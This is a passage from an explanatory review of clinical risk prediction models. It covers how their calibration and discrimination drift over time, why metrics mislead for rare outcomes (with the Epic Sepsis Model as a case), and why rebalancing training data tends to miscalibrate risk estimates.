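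The overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the overestimation mainly to the falling event rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to kidney injury. Machine learning models did not drift less than regression in every comparison. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, repeated the comparison for death within 30 days and found that a regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. A narrative review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, cites a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result, in which logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 in later patients while tree-based models had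 slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, EuroSCORE was predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

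The average predicted risk rose by more than a third because surgeons operated on older and sicker patients, but actual mortality fell. If patients with a given score had still died as often as before, mortality would have risen to about 5.6%. It was half that, so the risk at a given score roughly halved in ten years, a fall of about 7% a year. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives some likely reasons. Mortality among patients over 80 halved during that study, to 4.4% in its last year, while their average score stayed high. Anaesthesia and care around the operation improved, and patients may have become fitter for their age, which a score based on age and diagnoses would miss.

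The replacement, EuroSCORE II, was also wrong but did not drift much. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. It overestimated mortality from the beginning, with average quarterly predictions of 3.4% to 4.2% against actual mortality of 1.9% to 3.6%. But the calibration slope stayed close to 1, the AUROC averaged 0.86, and performance did not change substantially over the seven years, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths varied between 0.50 and 0.95, but an average quarter had only 103 deaths, so chance alone would move the ratio by about 20% in either direction. A hospital could mistake those swings for drift, and if it had never checked the model before, it could also think the constant overestimate was new.

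### Models that held up better

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined six models from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. Each hospital had separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, which were tested on patients from after the training period, up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the specialist centre, but the kidney-injury models stayed calibrated at both.

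The researchers suspect that the outcome labels explain the difference. The sepsis and delirium labels came from billing-style diagnosis codes, which depend on coding practice, while the kidney-injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values. If so, part of the apparent model failure was a change in record-keeping. They ruled out dataset size and outcome rarity as explanations, because neither shrinking the kidney-injury dataset nor making the outcome artificially rarer produced a shift.

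Although ranking stayed stable, the workload from alerts grew at the community hospital. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to growing numbers of observations in each patient's record. Records also grew at the specialist centre, but alert rates there barely changed.

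Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the models remained as useful as before. That conclusion depends heavily on the alert threshold. The sepsis model at the community hospital alerts at a risk of 2.67%, so the calculation treats 36 false alarms as no worse than one missed case. With that weighting, it takes a great many extra alerts to lower net benefit, and staff who are tired of alerts may not agree with the weighting. The study was also retrospective and evaluated each model at the end of the hospital stay, when the record was most complete.

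In a much larger study, a model was stable at first and then deteriorated quickly. The Care Assessment Needs score estimates the risk that a US veteran will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated it for more than five million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and the average predicted risk in December 2018 matched the observed rate of 3.9%. A year later the average prediction was still 3.9%, but only 3.1% of veterans died or entered hospital, so the prediction was about 25% too high.

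The positive predictive value among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Nearly all of this fall came from the outcome becoming rarer. The score flags a tenth of veterans regardless of how many will fall ill, and this tenth included about 48% of events in both years. With the same sensitivity, a fall in prevalence from 3.8% to 3.0% lowers the positive predictive value to about 14.4%. The score picked out high-risk veterans about as well as before, but it produced 18,288 more false positives a year.

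Kolla and colleagues associate the change with the covid-19 pandemic, which fits the later shifts in hospital admissions and telephone appointments. It fits the first drop less well, because the 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just begun to disrupt American hospitals. A change in how the health service recorded admissions might explain some of that drop.

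A few models have kept most of their performance for much longer:

- *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a score fitted to 2015 data, without changes, up to 2023. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.01. The intercept was −0.27 in 2017, 0.03 in 2021 and −0.15 in 2023, so the average error came and went instead of accumulating. This was a test on survey data, however, where hospital workflow has no influence.
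- In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a mortality model trained on Hong Kong data from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85 in patients from 2018. A model trained on 2017 data reached 0.88, and the best result, also 0.88, came from 2013 data. Ten years cost the model about 0.03 in AUROC, but that figure gives no information about calibration.
- *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model for death after surgery that lost a modest amount of AUROC in live use. Its developers had trained it on inpatients and outpatients and then used it on inpatients only. The missing low-risk outpatients could explain the drop even if the model had not aged.

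### How common and how fast is degradation?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of medical models that degrade. In the most quoted result, Vela and colleagues found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of a model and a dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that those combinations came from several fields and that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The hospital studies can't be used to estimate a rate either, because researchers tend to study drift where they expect it. Many of these studies also examined several models on the same patients, so one change in the hospital affects all the models. Most of the studies that measured calibration found that it worsened, while a large loss of AUROC is less common.

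EuroSCORE's decline was gradual, but a change of diagnosis codes can have a more abrupt effect. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained a separate mortality model on each year of a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019, and tested every model on every year. The results fell into two groups, before and after the switch to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes, which coincided with a loss of performance. The researchers had already translated both editions into the same broad categories, but this evidently did not remove the difference. The exact date of the break is uncertain because the database disguises admission dates by up to about a year.

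Deployed models can also underestimate risk. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated several years of use, including major disruptions. Without updates, the model ended with a calibration intercept of 0.32, meaning that the true odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted. With weekly retraining, the intercept was 0.03. The Brier scores differed less, at 0.123 without updates and 0.113 with weekly retraining. A hospital that planned its beds from the sum of the outdated model's predictions would have had too few, even though the model still ranked children adequately.

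### Does calibration really fail first?

Kopanitsa describes calibration drift as the early and dominant failure, with loss of discrimination following later. However, EuroSCORE still ranked patients as well after ten years as at the start, even though its predictions were by then nearly three times too high. Calibration can worsen without a fall in AUROC if better treatment lowers everyone's risk by a similar proportion.

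When the inputs get worse, both measures worsen at the same time, but the decline is clearer in one of them. Suppose a model has a single predictor $X$, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 both in patients with the event and in those without it, with means $d$ apart. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correct model adds $d$ to the log-odds for each unit increase in $X$.

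Now add random error with variance $s^2$ to the measurement. The means are still $d$ apart, but the standard deviation grows to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and the AUROC falls to $\Phi\!\left(d/\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}\right)$. The correct weight for the noisy predictor is only $d/(1+s^2)$, but the model still uses $d$, so its calibration slope is $1/(1+s^2)$. Writing $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the AUROC before and after gives

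$$\text{slope}=\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1)}{\Phi^{-1}(A_0)}\right)^2$$

For System A, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78. The values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 0.915 and 0.772, and the square of their ratio is 0.71, exactly the slope that Kopanitsa observed. The same calculation for all four systems gives:

| System | AUROC at validation and later | Slope expected from noise alone | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
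| A | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The close match for Systems A to C is partly luck, since the AUROCs are given to only two decimals and real models have many predictors, few of them normally distributed. Still, it shows that one gradual loss of data quality could have caused both declines. Noise would also help explain why the predictions became too high on average while the outcomes stayed about as common as before. When an outcome is rare, a random increase in the log-odds raises the predicted risk more than an equal decrease lowers it.

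In that case calibration was the more sensitive measure of the same damage in Systems A to C, and did not fail first. Judging by the published confidence intervals, System A's calibration slope fell by about 3.5 standard errors in the first six months, which is clear evidence of a problem. Its AUROC fell by about one standard error in the same patients, which is almost no evidence.

System D does not fit this explanation. It lost more ability to rank patients than any other system, with its AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.79, but its predictions became only slightly too extreme. That can happen when the software fails to extract a feature from a scan and substitutes the average value. The model then has less information, but its predictions also move closer together, so the calibration slope can stay near 1. Kopanitsa found that incomplete feature extraction became more common in the imaging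 data, though nobody has tested whether it caused the decline. A more uniform group of patients could have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, a hospital that monitored only the calibration slope would have seen little sign of the decline.

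## Why are models for rare outcomes hard to judge?

Hospitals can misjudge a model for a rare outcome even without data drift, because several common measures can look good when most of the alerts are false. Accuracy is the simplest example. If 1% of patients deteriorate, a program that never predicts deterioration is 99% accurate but misses every patient who deteriorates. A model that catches 80% of deteriorations and raises false alarms for 10% of the other patients is only 89.9% accurate.

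### The arithmetic of alerts

For example, the second model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, might score 10,000 patients on each of two wards.

| | Ward with 10% prevalence | Ward with 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alerts | 800 | 80 |
| False alerts | 900 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7.5% |
| Event-free share of patients without an alert | 97.6% | 99.8% |

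The number of false alerts hardly changes, because most patients on both wards are event-free. The number of true alerts falls tenfold. Bayes' rule gives the general relation, where $\pi$ is the prevalence:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

An alert from this model multiplies the odds of the event by 0.8/0.1 = 8 on either ward. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 8 to 99. For 47% of alerts on the second ward to be correct, the model would need a specificity of 99.1% at the same sensitivity.

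A hospital that accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one would benefit from the software on the first ward, where there is about one false alarm per true alarm. On the second ward there are more than twelve, so the hospital would do better with no alerts at all unless it raised the threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 85% on both wards and so doesn't show this difference. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, warns that balanced accuracy can overestimate clinical usefulness for this reason.

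Sensitivity and specificity also differ between groups of real patients, sometimes enough that the positive predictive value is higher where the outcome is rarer. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found sepsis in 0.7% of hospital stays by patients under 34 and in 7.0% of stays by those over 69. Yet the positive predictive value was 23% in the younger group and 14% in the older one, because young patients without sepsis seldom scored high. Specificity was 99.2% in the youngest group and 67.8% in the oldest. A hospital therefore has to count its false alarms, since it can't work them out from prevalence alone.

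### The precision-recall curve

Machine-learning researchers call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". A precision-recall curve plots one against the other as the alert threshold falls. For the invented hospital with four risk groups and an AUROC of 0.87, the curve has four points:

| Alert at a risk of | Patients with an alert | Events among them | Precision | Recall |
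|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| 7.5% or more | 600 | 70 | 11.7% | 70% |
| 1% or more | 2,000 | 84 | 4.2% | 84% |
| 0.2% or more (everyone) | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision, with each precision weighted by the recall gained at that step. Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.117 + 0.14 × 0.042 + 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.12. This is much lower than the AUROC of 0.87, but the two scales have different baselines. If a model assigns scores at random, the expected share of events among the patients it flags equals the prevalence at any threshold. A useless model therefore has an AUPRC of about 0.01 in this hospital and an AUROC of 0.5. If label shift raised the prevalence to 10%, the AUPRC would rise to 0.53 and the AUROC would still be 0.87.

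Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using the precision-recall curve when events are rare. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of event-free patients who get an alert. A share of 10% looks small on that axis, but on the second ward it means 990 false alarms, and they argue that readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Precision shows the problem directly. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, also caution that a high AUROC can accompany a very low positive predictive value, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the claim that the AUPRC is more informative for highly imbalanced data.

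McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that claim as a general rule. They write both areas in the same form. Take the score $t$ of each patient with the event in turn. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of event-free patients who score above $t$, and $F(t)$ the share of all patients who do. Averaging over the patients with the event gives

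$$\text{AUROC}=1-\text{mean}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\text{mean}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed prevalence, the AUPRC differs from the AUROC only in the division by $F(t)$. Because $F(t)$ is small for the highest scores, the AUPRC gives most weight to false alarms at the top of the list. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the event and the model ranks one of them second, just below an event-free patient. Swapping the two raises the average precision by 0.005. Swapping a similar pair around rank 1,000, where the patient with the event is the 80th found, raises it by about 1/6,000 as much. Either swap raises the AUROC by 1/990,000.

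Which mistakes matter more depends on how the hospital uses the scores, and can't be determined from the outcome's rarity alone. In cancer screening, the worst errors are cancers that receive low scores, and the AUPRC gives these errors almost no weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUPRC only when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

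One objection to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is that it can favour groups with a higher prevalence, because their patients tend to fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes to the scores by AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group, and in one version it made the ranking within the other group worse. The effect was mild in four real datasets and clearer where the groups' prevalences differed more. The theorem behind the objection also assumes perfect calibration in the low-prevalence group, so the size of the harm in a working hospital model is unknown.

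They found 424 papers that called the AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. But they mainly criticize using the AUPRC to choose between models, which mostly doesn't affect Saito and Rehmsmeier's point about how people read ROC plots.

Because AUPRC depends on prevalence, it is also hard to compare between studies. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 198,494 hospital encounters, using three definitions of sepsis.

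| Definition and its main use | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

The model scores highest on SEP-1 by AUROC but on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. Dividing each AUPRC by the outcome's prevalence, a crude correction, puts SEP-1 first again.

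Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures ranking and nothing else, but they add that no value of it can prove a model useful. They object that the AUPRC leaves out true negatives, the patients whom the model rightly spares an intervention. Of the 32 measures they reviewed, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, was the only one to fail both of their tests. A wrong model can beat the correct one on it, and it mixes statistical performance with clinical value without weighing the costs of errors. They recommend four things for every report:

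- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the event

For a rare outcome, net benefit does what advocates of the AUPRC want, because it counts every false alarm against the model.

### A small share of events, or too few events?

Class imbalance, which depends on the ratio between the classes, is different from scarcity, which depends on the number of events. A dataset of a million patients with a 1% prevalence is very imbalanced but contains 10,000 events, which is enough for most purposes. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulation studies in which researchers concluded that imbalance is not a problem in itself.

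The standard error of a log odds ratio shows why. Suppose a predictor is present in 20% of patients with the event and 10% of those without, so that it multiplies the odds by 2.25. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of patients with the event who do and don't have the predictor, and $c$ and $d$ are the same numbers for event-free patients, then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}$$

The smallest counts dominate the sum.

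| Patients with the event | Patients without it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 0.09 |

The estimate is least certain in the perfectly balanced dataset. Compared with the second row, ten times as many event-free patients barely reduce the error, while ten times as many events cut it by two thirds. With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 3.7, which is too wide to tell a weak predictor from a strong one. Rebalancing the training data changes the proportion of patients with the event but adds no new ones.

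The number of events also limits how precisely a model's performance can be measured. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 100 events has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, however many event-free patients the test includes. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the youngest and oldest groups each had about 7,700 hospital stays, but the youngest had 54 cases of sepsis and the oldest had 550. The interval for the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 in the youngest group and half as wide, 0.72 to 0.77, in the oldest.

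With very few events, even the confidence interval becomes unreliable. Dutta and colleagues had 1,397 obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis by the surveillance definition and one by the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC was 0.04 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05) for the first definition and 0.80 for the second. Each AUROC is the share of the other women who scored lower than the one patient with sepsis. The intervals are narrow because bootstrapping can only redraw that same patient, so they leave out the uncertainty about how the next case might differ.

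### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems released the first version of its sepsis model, a regression equation, in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off the model's alert in April 2020. In 2021, researchers there published an external validation using 38,455 pre-pandemic hospitalisations, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The software had recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

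A University of Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the outcome labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened.

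At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The Epic sepsis model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they responded every time the score passed 6 and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). Only 183 of the patients with alerts, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

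The rarity of sepsis was only part of the problem. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by 1.9. The model in the ward example, whose alerts multiply the odds by 8, would have reached a positive predictive value of 36% at the same prevalence. The negative predictive value of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because 93% of all the hospitalisations were free of sepsis.

Epic replied that the study had used a low threshold, which produces more false positives. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports that the company cited a South Carolina study linking the model to lower sepsis mortality. The threshold can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The South Carolina study compared periods before and after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues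 consider it prone to bias because it relied on billing codes and because greater awareness of sepsis could have added milder cases.

In a later Michigan study of 77,000 inpatients, the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when it was assessed. The first version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole stay, but only 62% of the time before they met the criteria for sepsis and 53%, close to chance, before anyone had ordered a blood culture. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers suspect that the model was detecting signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

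The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. They set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

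| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among analysed patients | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median predictions per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours. The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them.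 These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

MetroHealth had the least sepsis and the highest AUROC. Its patients typically stayed only a few hours, and a patient who receives 11 predictions has fewer chances of a false alarm than one who receives 93. Short visits by people who are not very ill also make it easier to rank patients by risk. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

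In 31,951 stays at three hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local training and found that its measured performance depended heavily on the unit of analysis. The usual method takes one score per stay. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one, but it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. When the team instead assessed the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later true ones.

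The hourly figure of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found for individual predictions over 12 hours. Local training may explain some of the difference. The method probably explains some too, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so giving patients higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not in itself raise the figure.

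None of these three evaluations measured whether the second version's alerts save lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

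## Does rebalancing the training data help?

When an outcome is rare, developers often rebalance the training data so that half the patients in it have the event, usually because their models seem to miss everyone who has it. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports a median sensitivity of 0% in simulations of an outcome that affects 1% of patients, when only a predicted risk of 50% or more counted as high. Hardly any patient reaches such a risk when the outcome is rare. Rebalancing raises sensitivity at the 50% threshold because it raises the predicted risks. Lowering the threshold achieves much the same without changing the model, and most careful comparisons have found that rebalancing doesn't improve how well models rank patients by risk.

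### How the methods work

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training patients have the event.

- *Random undersampling* discards event-free patients at random until 500 remain, so the model learns from 1,000 patients in all.
- *Random oversampling* draws patients with the event repeatedly until there are 9,500 of them, nearly all copies.
- *SMOTE* (synthetic minority oversampling technique) invents new patients with the event instead of copying real ones.
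- *Class weighting* keeps the data as they are but makes an error on a patient with the event count 19 times as much during training.

SMOTE takes a patient with the event, whose predictors are $x$, and finds the most similar other patients with the event, usually five. It places a new patient at a random point on the line between $x$ and one of these neighbours, $x'$:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u\,(x'-x),\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

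If the first patient is 60 with a lactate of 2.0, the neighbour is 70 with a lactate of 4.0, and $u$ is 0.3, the invented patient is 63 with a lactate of 2.6. The method suits continuous measurements, but if the first patient is a man coded 0 and the neighbour is a woman coded 1, it would code the invented patient's sex as 0.3, so developers have to round or use a variant. Andersen and colleagues warn that it can also produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient would have.

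The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a model with extreme class weights. Its developers gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. In logistic regression, this has the same effect as including 124 copies of the record of each person who died. Another model in the review used a balanced random forest, which undersamples separately for every tree.

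### Balancing as an artificial label shift

Random undersampling discards event-free patients without regard to their predictors, so those who remain resemble those removed, and only the prevalence changes. The developer has deliberately created a label shift, and the opposite shift occurs when the model is deployed.

Balancing a 5% outcome to 1:1 raises its odds in the training data to 1, but its odds in the hospital are still 1/19. The label-shift formula therefore divides the model's odds by 19. An output of 80% has odds of 4, which the formula corrects to 4/19, or a risk of about 17%.

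| Output of the balanced model | Actual risk when prevalence is 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 84% |

On the log-odds scale every prediction is too high by ln 19, so the calibration intercept should be −2.94, while the AUROC stays the same. Simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues agree with this calculation. For an outcome with a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives an intercept of −4.60, and the median intercepts they found after rebalancing were −4.5 or lower. The corresponding values are −2.20 and −2.1 or lower at a prevalence of 10%, and −0.85 and −0.7 or lower at 30%.

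*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues) analyses random under- and oversampling formally and proposes a correction for the resulting predictions. In simulations and in data from the International Stroke Trial, the corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well. But undersampling and then correcting the risks can at best recover the model that the full data would have given, and it trains that model on fewer patients.

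### Moving the threshold instead

In the 5% example, a balanced model gives an output of 50% to a patient whose actual risk is 5%. Alerting at 50% on the balanced model is therefore the same as alerting at the prevalence on the original one. The ovarian tumour data that van den Goorbergh and colleagues used show how close the match is in practice. They trained models on 2,695 premenopausal women, of whom 19.2% had a malignant tumour, and tested them on another 674. The figures for standard logistic regression, from van den Goorbergh and colleagues' supplement, are:

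| Training data | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 31% | 96% |
| Original | 19.2% | 71% | 76% |
| Undersampled | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| Oversampled | 50% | 70% | 77% |
| SMOTE | 50% | 69% | 78% |

All four models had an AUROC of 0.79 or 0.80. The original model had a calibration intercept of 0.06, while the three rebalanced models had intercepts of −1.32 to −1.50, close to the −1.44 predicted by the label-shift formula. At referral thresholds of 30% predicted risk and above, the rebalanced models had negative net benefit, so a surgeon using any of them to decide which women to refer would have done worse than by referring nobody.

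Rebalancing also hides a medical judgement about how many false alarms to accept for each true one. A threshold equal to the prevalence means accepting about four when a fifth of patients have the event, but 99 when one in a hundred does, although nobody chose either number. In the invented hospital, where 1% of patients deteriorate and staff accept nine false alarms for each true one, a balanced model with a 50% threshold would trigger alerts for 2,000 patients, of whom only 84 would deteriorate. That is 23 false alarms for each true one. If the hospital kept its 10% threshold, all 10,000 patients would set off an alert, because the balanced model would give even the lowest-risk patients, whose actual risk is 0.2%, an output of 17%.

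### Tests on simulated patients

If rebalancing helped a model learn, the model would rank patients by risk more accurately, which would raise its AUROC. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios and found that no form of rebalancing raised the median AUROC in any of them. The scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and a prevalence of 1%, 10% or 30%. For each scenario, they generated 2,000 training sets, and they tested every model on 100,000 new patients. The models were logistic regressions, with and without a penalty on large weights.

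Undersampling did the most damage when data were scarce. With 2,500 patients, a 1% outcome and 24 predictors, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without. The median AUROC of standard logistic regression fell from 0.69 to 0.59. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues report that the predictors perfectly separated the two groups of training patients in 62% of those runs, which leaves standard logistic regression with no finite solution.

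Shifting all the log-odds by a constant corrected the average predicted risk in nearly every scenario, but models trained with oversampling or SMOTE often still had a calibration slope below 1, meaning their predictions were too extreme. Oversampling turns 25 patients with the event into 2,475, and the model then overfits to chance characteristics of those 25.

Methods more flexible than logistic regression might have a greater need for balanced training data. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* with six algorithms, two of which (RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble) have undersampling built in. They ran each algorithm without correction and with four corrections: undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a cleaning step that removes patients whose outcome differs from that of most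 of their neighbours. They tested all 30 combinations on 2,000 datasets in each of 18 scenarios, with prevalences of 50%, 20% and 2%.

The table gives median results for an outcome that occurs in 2% of patients, with eight predictors and 1,797 training patients, about 36 of whom had the event. A support vector machine fits the best boundary between two classes. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

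| Algorithm | AUROC: original data | AUROC: undersampled | AUROC: SMOTE | Slope: original data | Slope: undersampled | Slope: SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

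Undersampling clearly helped the support vector machine and somewhat helped the random forest, but only brought them to about the level logistic regression had reached on the original data. The simulated predictors followed bell curves, which suits logistic regression, so the comparison may favor it. XGBoost ranked patients worse after every correction, and the two algorithms with built-in undersampling never beat plain logistic regression in this scenario.

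In the simulations, nearly all the rebalanced models overestimated risk, except the random forest with oversampling, which often stayed well calibrated. When Carriero and colleagues used real data to predict death within 90 days for 34,098 intensive care patients in Boston, every rebalanced model overestimated the risk. The random forest trained without rebalancing ranked patients by risk most accurately.

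They conclude that recalibration often can't undo the damage, but they tried only the simplest kind, which adds a constant to the log-odds and so can't change the calibration slope. After SMOTE, the support vector machine had a slope of 0.16, so a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponded to about a 1.4-fold difference in true odds. A method that also adjusts the slope would have repaired more of the damage.

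### Tests on real patients

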